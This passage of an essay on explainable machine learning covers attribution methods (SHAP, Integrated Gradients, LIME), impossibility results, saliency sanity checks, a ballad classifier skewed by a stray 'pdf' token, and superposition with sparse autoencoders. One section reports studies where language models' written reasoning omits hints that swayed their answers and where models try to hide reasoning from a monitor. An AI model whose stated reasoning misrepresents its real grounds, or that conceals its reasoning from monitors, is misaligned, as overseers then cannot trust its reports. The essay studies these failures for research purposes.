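The attributions for the bank's two models depend on how the program fills in values. Both models give the 1,000 borrowers an average score of 60% and a high-income applicant from the north 80%, so there are 20 points to divide between income and postcode. A program that fills in values independently gives all 20 to income in the income model and all 20 to postcode in the postcode model. Its results differ because it tests the models on combinations that never occurred in the records, such as a high income in the south. A program that follows the original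 definition gives each feature 10 points in both models, because in the records anyone's postcode reveals their income.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that the two definitions give the same values only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report theirs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty with redundant features, proving that SHAP generally violates a consistency condition for features derived from one another. SHAP can meet three other reliability conditions only under restrictive assumptions, such as a smooth model.

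### "A or B" and "A and B"

Even when everyone agrees on what a missing feature means, models that behave differently can have the same attribution. Suppose two models each take two inputs, A and B, which can be on or off. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is on, and the second outputs 1 only if both are on. When both inputs change from off in the baseline to on in the input being explained, each model's output rises from 0 to 1.

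In the "or" model, A raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, because B has already raised the output to 1. The average is 0.5. In the "and" model, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so the average is again 0.5. The same is true of B, so A and B each get an attribution of 0.5 in both models.

Suppose A is a steady job, B is a guarantor, and 1 means the bank grants the loan. An applicant who is about to lose the job wants to know whether the bank would still have granted the loan without it. It would under "A or B", but not under "A and B". This is a contrastive question, with refusal as the foil, and the attribution cannot answer it because it is the same under both rules.

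Other methods do better on this question. If the switches could also take values between 0 and 1, "A or B" could be written as $a + b - ab$ and "A and B" as $ab$. With both inputs on, the gradient for A is then 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. The results for LIME, leaving out its penalty, depend on how much weight it gives to copies that differ from the original:

| Method | A's attribution, "A or B" | A's attribution, "A and B" |
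|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, a tenth of the weight for each input switched off | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| *Actual fall in output when A goes off* | *0* | *1* |

The gradient can also miss inputs that matter. In the "or" model, it is zero for both inputs, although switching both off would change the output.

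Extra terms for combinations of features remove the ambiguity. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about Shapley values extended in this way. With all such terms included, "A or B" gets 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair, while "A and B" gets 0, 0 and 1. These numbers reproduce each model exactly. But ten features can need 1,023 terms and twenty can need over a million, so the method works best on simple models, which need little explanation. Erasmus and colleagues describe the same problem of a complete explanation that nobody can understand.

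### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that the problem extends far beyond small examples. The paper studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. In a linear method, if a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

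Completeness alone causes much of the difficulty, even in a model with one feature. Suppose an applicant with an income of £40,000 scores 60%, and the baseline income of £20,000 scores 40%. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +20 points, the difference between the two scores. But the score may still be rising at £40,000, or it may have peaked at £35,000 and be falling. The attribution is the same either way, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

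The theorem covers any rule for turning an attribution into a yes-or-no answer about how the model behaves near an input. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is its chance of saying no when the answer is no, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For complete and linear methods,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the model and said yes 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, so guessing already reaches this limit.

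The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away, as moderately sized neural networks can. The theorem does not cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly.

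The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still usually work. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For the simple family of functions $ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution indicated the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. The two tasks were to infer from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some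 of the tables, as the and/or example would suggest, but every method was close to guessing on images.

They propose querying the model about the specific question instead of using general-purpose attributions, as the bank could by changing the postcode on an application. This is reliable but can be slow. They calculate that, for a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which any of ten pixels affects the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

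The theorem shows how little a user can infer from an attribution method that has two particular properties. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, but SHAP has both.

Newer work extends the problem from one model to repeated training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by their overall importance. If two features carry similar information, a model may rely mostly on the first after one training run and on the second after a run with a different random seed. A faithful ranking then has to change between runs, because a fixed ranking would misdescribe one of the models unless it reported a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

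Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models repairs the instability. It brought the share of reversals below 1% and produces ties between interchangeable features. The average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but less useful to a loan applicant, because only one of those models made the decision. If that model relied on the postcode, a tie between postcode and income in the averaged values would hide this.

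### Maps that survive random weights

Some attribution methods fail because they produce nearly the same picture whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map of what it relies on should change.

Gradient maps did change, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients in a late layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map throughout. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its numbers became scrambled almost at once, but a map of their sizes alone still showed the bird in the photograph.

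In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model. People probably found the maps convincing because the outlines fell on the object they were looking at.

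Later tests narrow this finding to particular methods. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the same check on a newer type of image classifier, and its maps changed a great deal. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still be wrong about what would change the output.

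### Six methods and one prediction

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so using several may not make up for their separate weaknesses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs. For a network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.

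On the photographs, LIME and SHAP both worked with patches, and the rank correlation between them was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) both worked with single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey question about resolving these disagreements, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

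One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this approach, treating the amount of disagreement as something engineers can control. This could make a model easier to describe, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. For example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about "A or B" and "A and B", but neither answers the applicant's question.

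In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an attribution as a statistic, a summary of a complicated object, like an average or a *p*-value. They say a statistic has an "interpretation" if it clearly captures a question that people have. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the output, has one. Most attributions do not, because "which features are important?" is too vague to determine a single formula. Attribution methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, whereas the Shapley value answers a question few loan applicants have, about the average effect of adding a feature over all possible orders.

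Bordt and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean a fixed link between a formula and a question, which designers should settle before anyone uses the method. For Dobson, interpretation starts with what remains ambiguous afterwards. It therefore depends on the link that Bordt and colleagues describe, because a user who doesn't know which question a number answers can't examine the ambiguity in the model.

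### Reasons that language models give

A language model can also describe in words how it reached an answer, either by writing out its reasoning first or by justifying the answer afterwards. This description is much easier to read than a list of numbers. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

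In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had made the difference, so a faithful account should mention it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The design is good because it first establishes why the model gave one answer rather than another, then compares the model's account with that reason.

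A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, though. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then does part of the computation in the text. In their experiments on such tasks, models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help. So a model's stated reasons are more credible for a long calculation than for a quick judgement, such as whether an applicant seems reliable. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may well differ for newer ones.

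### The defence of post-hoc explanation

All these methods produce post-hoc explanations, and there is strong evidence against taking such explanations at face value. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts most of this evidence but argues that the explanations can still lead to knowledge, just as scientists routinely learn from models that are false in known ways. Oh proposes holding explanations to the same standard, which he calls "bounded factivity". Researchers should state the limits within which an approximation holds and test what it suggests against evidence from outside the model.

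His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes, since published as *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026). The team stained pancreas slices from 100 living donors, 35 of whom had diabetes. They trained networks to recognise the disease on slides from 75 donors and tested them on slides from the other 25, where the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.956. Pathologists cannot make this distinction with any certainty, so the networks had apparently detected something that people had missed.

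The researchers then used attributions and related maps to find the regions that influenced the networks' predictions. These included fat cells, connective tissue and islets (the clusters of cells that produce insulin). They measured what was in these regions and compared donors with and without diabetes, allowing for age, sex and weight. In donors with diabetes, the islets lay closer to fat cells (*p* = 0.007) and there was more connective tissue (*p* < 0.001).

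The defence works here because the conclusion depends on the measurements rather than the map. If the attribution had highlighted the wrong region, the measurements would probably have shown no difference, and the team would have lost some time. Even an unfaithful map could lead to a true hypothesis. The result is still provisional, since the measurements came from the same 100 donors whose slides the team had used to decide what to measure. With a second staining technique, which yielded fewer measurements per donor, none of the measurements was significantly related to having diabetes.

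Oh limits the argument to scientific work with models that researchers can examine freely, and leaves out generative models. Klein and colleagues wanted to learn about the pancreas, which they could measure, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know about the model and usually can't rerun it with a different postcode. Von Luxburg adds in a talk that a company explaining its own refusals may prefer whichever method gives the most convenient answer, and because the methods disagree, it has plenty of answers to choose from. Post-hoc explanations are therefore most useful to people who can check them, and the people affected by the decisions seldom can.

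### What a highlighted region means

Klein and colleagues write that their maps show which regions are important but "do not show why they are important". They treat finding out why as a separate task, and used measurements and the biological literature to do it.

An attribution can identify a feature that a network relies on without settling what that feature means. The best networks in the study by Klein and colleagues used slides stained for tubulin beta 3, a protein that marks nerve fibres, and gave this stain more weight in donors with diabetes. That could mean that diabetes alters the nerves in the pancreas. But islet cells also contain a little of the protein, so the networks may have responded to changes in the islets instead. The researchers say they can't tell whether the difference comes from the nerve fibres, the islet cells or both. Even a perfectly faithful attribution would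 leave this unresolved, because it would show only that the networks relied on the stain.

A sceptic about Dobson's broad claim would call this another gap in the explanation, and for the tubulin that seems right. A stain that marks only nerves could settle which reading is correct. But a more accurate attribution could not have closed the gap, because someone had to know what else contains the protein to see that there were two readings.

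Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, go further and reject the assumption that a model contains a meaning for explanation tools to uncover. In their view, much as in Gadamer's, an interpretation arises from the interaction between the model, the tool, the people using it and their circumstances. But who is looking does not change which cells contain the protein or what the network computes from the stain, and researchers can investigate that computation by examining the network's internals.

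## Case studies: opening text classifiers and Transformers

Dobson tried out many of his ideas on a small classifier of his own. In *Interpretable Outputs*, he trained it to sort early English texts into ballads, prayers and songs, and then looked up which words it relied on. The classifier was usually right, but the word that counted most towards "ballad" was "pdf".

### Ballads, prayers and songs

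The texts came from Early English Books Online, a collection of early printed books that the Text Creation Partnership had transcribed and tagged. Dobson extracted the passages tagged as ballads, prayers or songs, counted the words in each, trained the classifier on some and tested it on 2,000 others.

The classifier was a support vector machine, or SVM. In its simplest form, an SVM gives a passage a total for each category *k*:

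$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ reflects how often word *j* occurs in the passage, $w_{kj}$ is the weight learned for that word in category *k*, and $b_k$ is a constant. The passage gets the label with the highest total, so a word with a large positive weight counts strongly towards its category. Anyone who has the model can print all the weights.

Dobson's SVM labelled 92.3% of the test passages correctly but did much worse on ballads than on the rest. In the table, precision is the share of passages labelled with a category that belong to it, and recall is the share of a category's passages that the classifier labelled correctly.

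| Category | Test passages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad | 116 | 80% | 41% |
| Prayer | 1,151 | 99% | 95% |
| Song | 733 | 85% | 97% |

The classifier found about 48 of the 116 ballads. The misses had little effect on overall accuracy because ballads made up less than 6% of the test. A classifier that missed every ballad and got everything else right would have scored 94.2%.

Dobson also printed the confusion matrix, a table of how many passages from each category received each label. It showed that the classifier had labelled many of the missing ballads as songs. But a confusion matrix counts only labels, so it couldn't show which words had led the classifier to either answer.

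### Tracing "pdf"

The words with the largest weights for ballads were "pdf" (3.644), "page" (2.346), "ballad" (2.279) and "tune" (1.785). Because "pdf" could not have come from the early modern texts themselves, Dobson added up its column in the table of word counts and compared the rows for the three categories. The word occurred 382 times in the training passages, mostly in ballads. It came from comments in the files, such as "PDF PAGE 1", which recorded where the material was in the scanned pages. Dobson had accidentally extracted these comments along with the text. They probably also explain the weight for "page".

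The test could not reveal this mistake because Dobson had prepared all the passages the same way before dividing them into training and test sets. If the comments were also more common in the test ballads, the mistake would have raised the classifier's score by helping it identify those ballads.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar case from 2019, in which an image classifier identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. It compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1911 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, so he must have been reacting to the questioner's posture.

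The equivalent test for the ballads would be to delete the comments and retrain the classifier. Dobson reports no result for this test, so his case shows that "pdf" had the largest weight, but not how many ballads the classifier would have missed without it.

### What "amen" and "thy" leave open

The comments Dobson found fully explained "pdf", but "amen" (5.614), the strongest word for prayers, still needs interpretation. Its weight helps explain why the classifier recognised prayers, but its significance for prayer as a genre is unclear. Since "amen" usually ends a prayer, the classifier may have learned to recognise the ending and little about what comes before it. "Thy" (1.806) fits the idea that a prayer is addressed to somebody. But songs and ballads also address people, so a reader has to check the passages to see whether "thy" refers to God or a lover.

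"Tune" is harder to classify as evidence or error. Ballad sheets often named the tune for singing the ballad, so the word may come from a printed instruction rather than the verses. The "PDF PAGE 1" comments, added a few centuries later, are also a kind of instruction. Most people would keep "tune" and discard "pdf", but that choice depends on a view of what belongs to a ballad, which the weights don't provide.

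Spelling also makes some of the weights hard to interpret. Eight of the 30 strongest ballad words contain the long s (ſ), an old form of the letter, as in "ſaid" and "engliſh". The classifier treats "song" (7.892) and "ſong" (1.549) as different words. The weight of "ſaid" could therefore reflect how much speech ballads report, when they were printed, or how they were transcribed. A sceptic about Dobson's broad claim could point out that researchers can separate these possibilities by standardising the spelling and retraining the classifier. That would show whether spelling had helped the classifier, but not whether printers' habits are part of what makes a text a ballad.

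### Two classifiers, two lists of words

Dobson then trained another type of classifier, Naïve Bayes, on the same data. It estimates how common each word is in each category and combines these estimates into a probability for each label. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 94%, but its list of the 30 top words for ballads began with "did", "thy" and "thou" and did not include "pdf". Dobson asks whether a distinction between genres is real if two classifiers both find it using different words, and why any particular word should then matter. He admits that these questions are difficult, but still holds that the words are worth studying.

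However, the two lists are less comparable than they look, because an SVM weight measures how well a word separates one category from the others, while Dobson's figures for Naïve Bayes measure how common the word is within a category. That is why "thy" is among the top two words for ballads, prayers and songs. The Naïve Bayes figures are logarithms. The figure for "thy" is −3.224 in prayers and −5.467 in ballads, so the word is about $e^{2.243} \approx 9.4$ times as common in prayers as in ballads. It is about four times as common in prayers as in songs. Ranking words by these ratios would allow a fairer comparison with the SVM's list.

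Dobson also writes that Naïve Bayes is worse at classifying ballads, and suggests that this may be because "pdf" and "page" matter less to it. His figures mostly contradict this. Naïve Bayes found about 67 ballads (58%), compared with the SVM's 48. Its precision was lower (66% against 80%), but its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of ballads found, was higher (0.62 against 0.54). The classifier that relied less on the stray comments therefore found more ballads, but also raised more false alarms.

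Dobson wants humanists who are choosing an algorithm to value access to its features as much as its accuracy. The *k*-nearest neighbours method, for example, labels a text according to the most similar training texts. It is easy to describe but does not readily show what made the texts similar. Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So chose Naïve Bayes for a study of English-language haiku partly because it provides probabilities and lets researchers find out why it misclassified a poem. Dobson approves of publishing such probabilities and objects only when researchers present scores alone.

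Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), who study classification in cultural research, say that whether a model needs to be interpretable depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to isolate how one attribute affects a category needs a model they can interpret, but someone who only needs accurate labels may not. This seems right, although the "pdf" example shows that a model that labels one collection accurately may not do so on another.

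### Counts without words, and topics without numbers

Dobson could trace "pdf" only because of how he had stored the word counts. Scikit-learn, a programming library, offers two tools for turning texts into a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. CountVectorizer keeps a list of which word belongs to which column. HashingVectorizer uses a formula to turn each word into a column number and keeps no list. This saves memory with very large collections, but the formula can't be reversed to recover a word from its column number, and two words occasionally share a column.

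With HashingVectorizer, Dobson could have trained a similarly accurate classifier and learned only that some numbered column counted most towards "ballad". Someone with the texts could run every word through the hash function to find which ones map to that column, but a reader with only the table would have to guess. Researchers who share such a table are being open about their work, as Dobson notes, but readers still can't examine the vocabulary.

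Dobson's other example concerns topic models, programs that sort words into groups according to which texts they occur in. The computer scientist David Blei ran one with 100 topics on 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* and published the 15 most frequent words of several topics under the headings "Genetics", "Evolution", "Disease" and "Computers". Blei chose these headings himself, because the program had produced only the groups. Dobson objects that readers can't see how Blei chose them, though he doesn't argue that they are wrong. He also objects that readers can't see how much each word contributed to its group, although the software can supply those numbers.

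The words in the "Disease" topic include "bacteria", "malaria", "parasite" and "tuberculosis", but none refers to cancer or heart disease. "Infectious disease" would be a better heading, and a historian who used Blei's heading to measure how much *Science* wrote about disease could get the wrong answer.

### Seven strategies for Transformers

Dobson connects this kind of inspection with what Karin van Es and colleagues call tool criticism, the study of how a research tool affects results, including through its data, workings, interface and built-in assumptions. *HistoRAG* (2026), which describes a tool for historians, takes a similar approach to generated text. The tool prompts a language model to describe how sources discuss a theme across decades, and historians treat the answer as a proposed interpretation.

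Dobson's 2023 essay applies tool criticism to Transformers, which have no short list of word weights to print. It describes seven strategies but illustrates them mostly with other people's findings. The essay is therefore better evidence that humanists can examine these models than of what they will find.

*Examining the training data.* People can read the texts a model learned from if its makers release them. One public collection, The Pile, combines 22 smaller ones, including medical articles and emails from the energy company Enron. Other collections are private or lost. A newer approach is to limit the training data. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) describes Talkie-1930, a language model trained only on texts from 1930 or earlier. There is some evidence that limiting the data matters. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past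 without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) trained a modern model further on period prose. Its imitations fooled an automated judge, but human readers could tell them from real historical texts.

Fabian Offert and Thao Phan gave the image generator DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "A sign that spells". They concluded from the pictures that OpenAI was adding words about diversity to users' requests. Prompts can also make a model reproduce its training texts. But a likely continuation may come from one memorised passage or from a pattern across thousands, and the output also depends on settings that control randomness.

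Jill Walker Rettberg studies a classifier's false positives to find ambiguities in its categories, such as whether an action is active or passive. Researchers can also test a classifier on inputs that fit two categories. A psalm set to music would be a good test for Dobson's classifier, since "psalme" is its fourth-strongest word for songs. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) argues that literary scholars should join this work, including on red teams, which attack models to find their faults.

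*Examining the model's parts.* A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, with 768 numbers in the basic version of BERT. A word's embedding changes with the sentence it appears in, so a scholar could extract the embedding for every use of "liberty" in an archive and see which uses are closest. Plotting the embeddings means reducing the 768 numbers to two or three, which distorts the distances. Dobson reports research showing that lower layers handle simpler features of language and higher layers depend more on context. He suggests that researchers can switch off parts of a model to see what they contribute.

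A heatmap can show how strongly an attention head connects each pair of words. The pattern may be evidence that the head specialises in some grammatical relation, but even a small model has many heads to check.

A researcher can train an SVM to reproduce a Transformer's labels and then print the SVM's word weights. Dobson accepts that this can't explain how the Transformer works, which is also Rudin's objection to imitations. The weights can still show which words go with which labels, and "pdf" might well have been among them. Dobson also recommends probes, but the experiment with random weights showed that a probe can succeed even on an untrained network.

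Programmers can add hooks, which are pieces of code that record a network's internal values while it trains or runs. This requires access to the model itself, whereas anyone with a chatbot can try prompting.

Benabdallah's *Interpretative Interfaces* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining a system's behaviour from being able to probe and interpret it directly. All seven strategies involve something like this direct probing. But most of what they reveal is either an explanation or evidence for one, and Dobson says less about how a scholar should get from there to a meaning.

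### Style or memory

*Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) uses several of these strategies. The researchers trained language models to identify the author of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The sentences came from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937, and the researchers kept one novel by each author out of training. The two best models, Llama-3 and Flan-T5, were right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

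The researchers had asked both models to name the authors before this training. Llama-3 identified the author correctly for 33% of the excerpts, and Flan-T5 for only one excerpt (0.01%). Llama-3 did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages, so it had probably memorised parts of famous novels. It named Dickens for 88% of his excerpts before training but only 44% after. Of the 134 Dickens excerpts it got right after training, it had got 133 right before. For Marie Corelli, a less famous novelist, its accuracy rose from 1.3% to 62%.

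So a correct answer of "Dickens" may depend on memory, while a correct answer of "Corelli" probably depends on style learned in training. A scholar who took the model's accuracy as evidence that Dickens has a recognisable style would make the same mistake as in the "pdf" example, although nothing is wrong with the data here.

To find out what the models relied on, Hicke and Mimno altered the sentences. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy so much that Flan-T5 did worse than an SVM that ignores word order. Removing capital letters and punctuation made it slightly harder to identify authors but hardly affected a second task, identifying a novel's genre. This makes sense, since authors have punctuation habits that a whole genre is unlikely to share.

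Looking inside Flan-T5 was less conclusive. Averaging the Shapley values for each word picked out rare words and names, while summing them picked out the most common words, and neither gave a clear account of style. Attention weights were more informative. The words that most distinguished women authors were "her" and "she", whereas the only pronouns among the 50 most distinctive words for men were "we", "us", "our" and "his". Hicke and Mimno suggest that women may have written about women more often, or differently. Counting pronouns could test whether they did so more often, but someone would have to read the novels to tell whether they did so differently.

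Johnson (2025), in *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction*, uses simpler tools, such as logistic regression and word counts, whose features are easy to inspect. Johnson asks whether literary fiction differs from romance, mystery and science fiction in form, or whether institutions such as publishers create the distinction. Johnson finds significant differences in form, but also that being a woman "narrows and blurs the target" for a novel to count as literary. The second finding is about the people who assign the categories, so explaining the classifier better could not alone have produced it.

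### How much one case can show

Dobson's ballad experiment shows that a classifier can be highly accurate without having learned anything about the genre. This holds even though the classifier was small and he describes the experiment as trivial.

These case studies can't show how often high scores hide such errors. People publish cases like "pdf" and the copyright tags because they are striking, and nobody counts the classifiers that someone inspected and found sound. Errors that look plausible may also go unnoticed, since a word like "ſaid" doesn't stand out in a list of early modern words the way "pdf" does. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose classifiers at random and inspect them all in the same way.

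In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) warn that critics of AI tend to overestimate how much individual samples explain. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) defends starting from specific objects, such as a poem or a single language model, and building theories from them. A single case can suggest a good theory, but researchers have to test it on other cases. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compared feature attributions from four versions of BERT and found that the pattern on one set of legal texts reversed on another. A researcher who had used only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the models.

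Better tools could make inspection less dependent on noticing an odd word. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) breaks a news classifier's internal activity into features and calculates a separate confusion matrix for the texts that activate each one. This links the classifier's mistakes to what it may have been responding to, which Dobson's single matrix could not do. One feature activates on snippets of text that the researchers describe as sports statistics.

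## Laboratory experiments on ambiguity inside neural networks

Each weight Dobson looked up for "ballad" belonged to a word, but the units inside a deep network have no labels. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on one number, its activation, and researchers have to work out what the neuron responds to. Sometimes it responds to several things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, because it seems to have more than one meaning.

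If most neurons were like this, examining the inside of a network would reveal new ambiguities instead of resolving old ones, as we would expect from Dobson's broad claim. So it matters why the neuron responds to both.

### Three features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature instead of a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studied this idea in very small networks.

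Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose they respond to three features like this:

| Feature in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| Lettering | −1.00 | 0.00 |

On a graph with one axis for each neuron, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.5 for both a cat face and a car front, so anyone looking only at that neuron can't tell them apart.

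The two neurons together can. To measure a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. For a picture with only a cat face in it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cat face:}\quad & 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.87 \times 0.87 \approx 1 \\
\text{car front:}\quad & 0.50 \times 0.50 - 0.87 \times 0.87 \approx -0.5 \\
\text{lettering:}\quad & -1 \times 0.50 + 0 \times 0.87 = -0.5
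\end{aligned}$$

Many networks turn negative results into zeros, which would leave only the cat face.

Superposition works only for features that rarely appear together. A picture containing both a cat face and a car front gives activations of 1 and 0, and each feature then measures 0.5, half its proper strength. If the picture also contains lettering, the activations cancel to 0 and 0, the same as for an empty picture.

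Neuron 1 is ambiguous in this example, but later layers use both neurons, so the network can still tell cats from cars. Someone who concluded from neuron 1 that the network confuses the two would have interpreted too small a part of it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the size of the list

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers have to find the combinations. Their usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

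$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one input. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could recover the three rows of the table, and each feature would respond to one thing.

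Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the number of features and the size of the penalty λ, and these choices affect which features appear. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature in the smaller autoencoder. Others improved its reconstruction when added, because they captured information it had missed. But the larger set of features wasn't made of simpler parts. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, many split into several others. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

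Even the random numbers at the start of training affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only these numbers between runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in every run they compared.

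The penalty accounts for some of this. Suppose "cat" and "snow" are two features at right angles, both present with strength 1. Listing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "cat on snow" feature, halfway between them and of the same length, could rebuild the same activations with strength √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare capacity can reduce the penalty by adding the combined feature, while a smaller one may do better to keep the two general ones. The resulting list depends on both the network and the number of features the researcher allowed.

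Reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether the features are useful. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls "pretty mediocre metrics" and learning little in the first half of that year. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team has since turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress.

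### A dispute over the cat and the car

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, was one of the researchers who first presented the evidence for that explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars seemed, when re-examined, to be responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

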